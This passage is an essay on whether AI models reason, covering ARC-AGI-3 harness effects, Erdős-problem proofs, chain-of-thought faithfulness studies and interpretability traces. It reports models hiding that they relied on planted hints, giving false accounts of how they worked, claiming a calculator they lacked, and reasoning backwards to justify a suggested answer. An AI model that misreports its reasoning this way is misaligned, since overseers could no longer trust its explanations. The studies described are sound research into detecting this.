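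The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. After the easy first level, random play should win no more than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 games are public. The foundation keeps another 110 private and uses half of those to test commercial models. The private games' mechanics are mostly different from those of the public games.

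The score compares a system's actions with people's. If the typical person who finishes a level needs h actions and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%, though in practice the testers stop a run at five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that finishes only the first three, matching people on the second and taking twice as many actions on the other two, scores

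(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 20%.

A system that tries everything until something works gets almost no credit, even if it wins.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished it, so an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

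### One model, two scores

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the March release, with a score of 0.50% in the April revision of the foundation's paper. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six settings of how much the model reasons before acting.

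| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long.

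OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still large.

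TNW's headline is exaggerated, however. The adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. With much the same kind of memory, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. Most of the difference in scores must therefore come from the models.

A harness can also supply the strategy, in which case the score partly measures the skill of the people who wrote the harness. One harness that researchers had tailored to a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also wrote a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves from a very small lookup table.

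The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but its score also depends on the separate skill of writing notes for a player who will remember nothing else. The people who set the human baseline remembered their own thoughts between moves, and would probably have done much worse without those memories. The adapter is therefore the fairer test of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules.

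Astra's play also doesn't look like trial and error. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the Standard harness, it invented a shorthand for its notes, writing plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving coloured parts of a mechanism. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines able to win to still need far more exploration than people.

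ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on generated games resembling these. Such training would not have let Astra memorise the private games, and people who have played many video games also start with an advantage. But it would make the result weaker evidence of how Astra would perform in situations unlike small games. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

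As another natural test of novelty, OpenAI mentions a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised advice about that game, though it could have memorised advice about the first Slay the Spire.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved problems rule out a stored solution more reliably than private games do. Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them online, chose 68 of the open problems for their interest and difficulty, and the research organisation Epoch AI turned those 68 into a test. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and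 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use a stored collection of mathematics papers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, most of them with a larger budget. Astra solved five problems at least once, but failed in all 172 attempts on most of the others.

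These failures are very weak evidence about whether a model can reason, because expert mathematicians had failed on the same problems, often for decades. In some cases, a model may have found the right idea but the money ran out before it finished writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

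Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month. The release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had already complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points to the First Proof project as a better-controlled test. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. For seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that received a passing grade. Failure on these problems is more informative than failure on open ones, because somebody is known to have found a proof.

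### New proofs from old methods

A model could solve an open problem by recombining methods it has read about. One of Astra's five solutions, which concerns a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós, shows what that can involve. A graph is a network of dots and lines, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that any graph with n dots and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k dots, provided n is at least k. For example, any graph with ten dots and 11 lines would contain every tree with four dots.

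Astra's proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise, counts the same thing in two ways. Suppose the graph has m lines. Put its dots in any order, then pick a later dot that shares a line with the first. There are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this, where (n − 1)! means 1 × 2 × … × (n − 1). The harder step shows that if the graph lacks some tree with k dots, there can be at most (k − 2)n! ways. So

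2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more lines than this must therefore contain the tree. The proof uses two standard techniques, counting in two ways and, for the harder step, induction. But for more than sixty years nobody had found a way to combine them that settled the whole conjecture.

Human proofs often recombine known ideas too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often arrange existing ideas in a new way, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Recombination therefore doesn't distinguish machine proofs from human ones. Blind recombination would, but it would take far too long. If a proof had 30 steps and the solver could choose among 50 moves at each, there would be 50³⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹ sequences to try. Lean can reject invalid steps, but it can't identify which valid ones are worth taking. Astra must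 have some way of choosing promising steps, even if it learned to do so from other people's proofs, as mathematicians largely do.

Two further details are evidence against simple copying. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's four proofs of one conjecture contained three different arguments, which is hard to explain if Astra was retrieving a single hidden proof. Astra also contradicted what experts had expected about colouring graphs, which means colouring dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be very nearly colourable with two colours and yet need infinitely many, however strictly "very nearly" was defined. Astra proved that three colours are always enough under a strict enough definition. A model that only repeated opinions from its training text would have tried to prove what Erdős and his colleagues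 suspected.

None of this shows that the proofs contain deep new ideas, and mathematicians have only begun to study them. Tao stresses that the models depend on theories that people built and reorganised over centuries. Most mathematicians depend on these theories too, but some also create them. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it.

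### Withholding the ideas

Epoch's test already uses a cut-off date. By late October, the latest published cut-off of any model it had tested was June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions appeared. The models therefore could not have read the solutions, though they could have read almost everything published before their cut-offs.

A stricter experiment would train a model only on text from before a discovery, so that it had neither the solution nor the ideas behind it, and then ask the question that the discovery answered. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a related proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, the "AlphaZero Test". The name recalls a program that learned chess and Go without studying human games. A theorem-proving program would receive an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a limit on the size of the numbers in a certain sequence, and would have to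 decide whether it is true without outside data or any of the theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using geometrical methods that others had spent years developing. Failure would therefore be little evidence that the program cannot reason, but success without those methods would be extraordinary evidence that it can.

Researchers have run a similar test on a small scale with grammar. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs stood next to each other. The models still made the verb agree when many words came between it and the subject. The grammar rule is far simpler than a mathematical theory, but the researchers knew exactly what they had withheld. A cut-off date is a less reliable barrier, since a modern editor's footnote in an old book can reveal a later discovery. Old text is also scarce, so a model trained on it may fail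 because it is weak in general. A tester could check for this with problems that people had solved before the cut-off.

### General reasoning or a collection of skills

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025) thinks that language models already reason in general. The standard he sets in *Language and Thought* is modest. A system must regularly draw reasonably good conclusions across many subjects, without relying only on memorisation. He argues that only AI systems with extensive training in language meet this standard, because language leaves out most irrelevant detail. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about as much storage as *War and Peace*, so a system that works with words has much less to process.

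Rothschild is right that models do not simply copy, but he concludes too quickly that they reason. He claims that even choosing which stored text to produce is a difficult problem of inference. But a search engine also chooses texts, and a learned surface pattern can produce new sentences without any reasoning. As an example, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, and it answered that the roll would move towards the lower side. A follow-up could ask about a roll standing on its end, which a slight tilt would probably not move.

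The opposing view is that models have a large collection of skills, each acquired by training on one kind of task. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models do well where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly, as in programming, while human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a subject. The claim about people is too strong, since someone who knows no chemistry cannot plan the synthesis of a drug. But the models' record in the first half of 2026 was uneven. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding problem in graph theory, the cycle double cover conjecture, yet it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public had finished without having seen them before. In this it seemed to resemble Descartes's clock, which keeps time better than any person but can do nothing else.

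Much of that contrast came from the way the test was run. On the public games, Sol scored roughly 35 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person, and restoring its memory raised its score by 25 points. OpenAI made both measurements and has an interest in the result, but Astra's scores in ARC Prize's own tests support the same conclusion.

Some simple weaknesses remain. Astra can play the games almost perfectly, but it scored only 17.5% with the Standard harness at low effort, apparently because it did not keep the information it needed between moves. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the most original part. A student presenting her own proof would be less likely to do this. He expects models to improve at this.

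A list of failures goes out of date quickly, so how models overcome them matters more. If a model improves at each task only after its developers train it on that kind of task, they are adding special arrangements one by one, as Descartes thought a builder would have to. If it also improves at tasks they did not prepare it for, the skill is more general. Astra's gains on both the games and the Erdős problems are only weak evidence of more general skill, because OpenAI may have trained it for both.

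Outsiders could test this without knowing how a company trains its models. They could write ten unrelated kinds of task, keep them secret until a new model is finished, and then compare its results with the previous model's. Special preparation could explain improvement on two or three kinds of task, but improvement on nearly all ten would be hard to explain that way. Some of the tasks should have no clear signal of success. A game shows when the player has finished a level, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but a host who notices a faint smell of smoke at night has to decide whether to wake the guests without knowing whether there is a fire.

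## Stated reasons and inner workings

When behaviour leaves it unclear whether someone reasoned, people usually ask for an explanation. A host who smells smoke and wakes the guests, for example, can say why he did it. A tester can ask a machine too, and many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text accurately recorded how a model reached its answer, a tester could read it to see whether the model had worked anything out.

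### The hint experiment

Researchers can check the record by influencing a model's answer in a known way and seeing whether the model mentions the influence. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. Young repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 models whose weights are public. Young's version has four steps.

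1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer. Suppose the model chooses B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning admits that the model relied on the hint.

If a hint giving a professor's opinion leads a model to answer D, but the model justifies D only with chemistry, its stated reasoning omits what determined the answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

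Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. On average the models switched to the suggested answer in 20% to 45% of trials. The table gives results for eight of the models. The other four admitted relying on the hint in 56% to 63% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the admissions, and a rougher keyword search produced the last two columns.

| Model | Admits relying on the hint | Mentions it in the reasoning | Mentions it in the final answer |
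|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate was almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a wider range of admissions. The marking method does affect the rate. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a method that accepted almost any mention of the professor gave a rate of 97.3%, but the rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many models apparently mentioned the professor and then argued for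 the answer as if they had reached it independently.

Young takes the low figures in the last column as a sign that models suppress the admission in their final answers. But the instructions asked the models only to select one option, so they had little reason to explain themselves there.

Commercial models also follow hints without saying so. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which used medical questions, ChatGPT adopted a wrong hint 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

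### Incomplete and false explanations

A model might leave out the hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones, since no short text could describe everything that happens in a large network. They took written reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the answer had depended on the text. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The written reasoning of these small models therefore sometimes helped to produce the answer rather than only explaining it afterwards.

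Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question many times. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent dishonesty is incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its attempts would do about as well, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. When the hint was in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

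A hint's effect may also be hard for a model to report. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could lead the model into one plainly illogical argument, or could introduce a slight bias that builds up silently. To tell these apart, the researchers restart the reasoning at different points and see how the final answers change. If the bias is spread over fifty sentences, the model might not have been able to notice it at any single step.

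*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading explanations even without planted hints, which are artificial. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions. It might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely reliable.

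A model that follows a hint may still be reasoning, since trusting a professor about her own subject is often sensible. The written argument from chemistry is misleading about why the model chose D, but the choice may have come from a reasonable inference about whom to believe.

### People's explanations of themselves

People also give false reasons for what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an example in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, from an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging as he wandered round the room. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it and caught it while holding the other.

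Maier then asked them how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not.

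These people had solved a practical problem and could see why a swinging cord would come within reach. Their mistakes about where the idea came from are not evidence that they failed to reason. By the same standard, a model's false account of how it reached an answer does not show that the answer was mechanical.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their minds. The explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

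Results of this kind usually show that a group was influenced, but not whose explanation was false. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave that answer would therefore have given it anyway, and for some of them an explanation such as "My mother uses Tide" may have been true.

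In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual explains a choice they did not make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported later.

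Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he had liked the other woman's dark hair, which could not have been his reason. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswitched choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that follow-up interviews confirmed participants had not merely been afraid to say something was odd.

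The experiment shows that a person can invent a fluent and specific explanation on the spot and believe it. It does not show that ordinary explanations are usually false. Even after a swap, some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile that the other woman did not have.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes using a similar trick on language models. Researchers planted a reason in a model's own written reasoning, for example that it should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The planted reasons affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them.

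### Dallas, Texas and Austin

If a system's answers and explanations don't settle how it works, a tester can look inside it, as Block's argument about inner processing would suggest. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have produced the same answer by recalling a stored completion or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas.

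A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the network that is easier to interpret. It contains 30 million features, units that are seldom active and often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could trace which features strengthened which others. The Dallas features strengthened the Texas features, which together with the "capital" features strengthened Austin.

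They then tested this explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare it to name a capital, it continued with something that was not a capital. Finally, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

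A stored pairing of the prompt with "Austin" could not produce this result. The last step finds the capital of whichever state the model currently represents, so it can work for other states too. This is a small piece of reasoning, although it only joins two familiar facts.

The trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped the intermediate step of Texas. The model had apparently learned to associate the two cities as well as to work out the answer, and both routes contributed to its output. A tester trying to tell reasoning from learned association may therefore find that an answer came from both.

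In July 2026, Anthropic reported a more general result of this kind. When a representation of France is active in a part of Claude's processing that the researchers call the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space with the small fraction of human brain activity that people can put into words and reason with. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

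If that result holds up, much of fluent conversation does not depend on the processes the model uses for deliberate reasoning. This would help explain why ordinary conversation reveals so little about reasoning. But Anthropic was studying its own model, so independent checks matter. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is a start, reproducing a small example on an open model.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the last digits and a memorised table of one-digit sums to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

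When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, by whatever method worked, while it learned to explain addition from texts by people who use the school method.

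A tester who trusted the explanation would credit the model with the wrong method. But a false explanation does not mean that the model merely memorised the sum, and parts of its adding method also work where nobody has asked for a sum. In a list of references to scientific papers, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. It counted the volumes from 1959 and predicted 1995, using the same feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

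This is good evidence that the model does not use a stored answer to 36 + 59. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a pocket calculator also has a general method for adding. Recognising that a volume number and a journal's age determine a year takes more understanding than the addition, and Lindsey and colleagues have not yet explained how the model does it.

### Working backwards from a hint

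The same tracing can show what happens when written reasoning follows a hint. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot compute such a cosine directly. In one version it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, but the trace showed only a guess.

In another version, the prompt said that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5 to find a value that would give that answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed a real calculation, and wrong suggestions did not change the final answer.

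The model took its answer from the questioner, as Clever Hans did, but it also worked out a calculation that would appear to justify the answer. Choosing 0.8 took a little reasoning, but about which value would lead to that answer rather than about the cosine. The square root problem is more reassuring because it shows that written steps can match the process that produced the answer.

### The limits of looking inside

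Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, so they show that these processes can occur but not how common they are. The readable substitute also reproduces the model imperfectly. Changing features in the original model guards against some errors, but a successful change may still leave other parts of the process unexplained.

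One large gap in the method is that it does not trace why the model attends to a particular word. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one word to another, so the method cannot explain why the model used the suggested 4. A trace that shows no calculation also does not prove that the model did none. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to selected parts of written reasoning to automatically detect mismatches with the model's inner workings, but its traces are also only approximations.

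Even a complete trace would need interpreting, because researchers have not agreed on what reasoning must look like inside. Intermediate steps are not enough, since a calculator has them too. Requiring the steps that people take would be too strict, and nobody knows in detail what those are. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head may also estimate the size of the answer and check the last digit, and she would still be working out the sum.

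A trace is most useful to a tester when it predicts behaviour that the rival explanation does not. If the model adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, its wrong answers should often have the right last digit but be ten too high or ten too low. When the correct sum is 95, someone who forgets to carry would answer 85, never 105. A tester could collect the model's wrong sums and count how many are too high.
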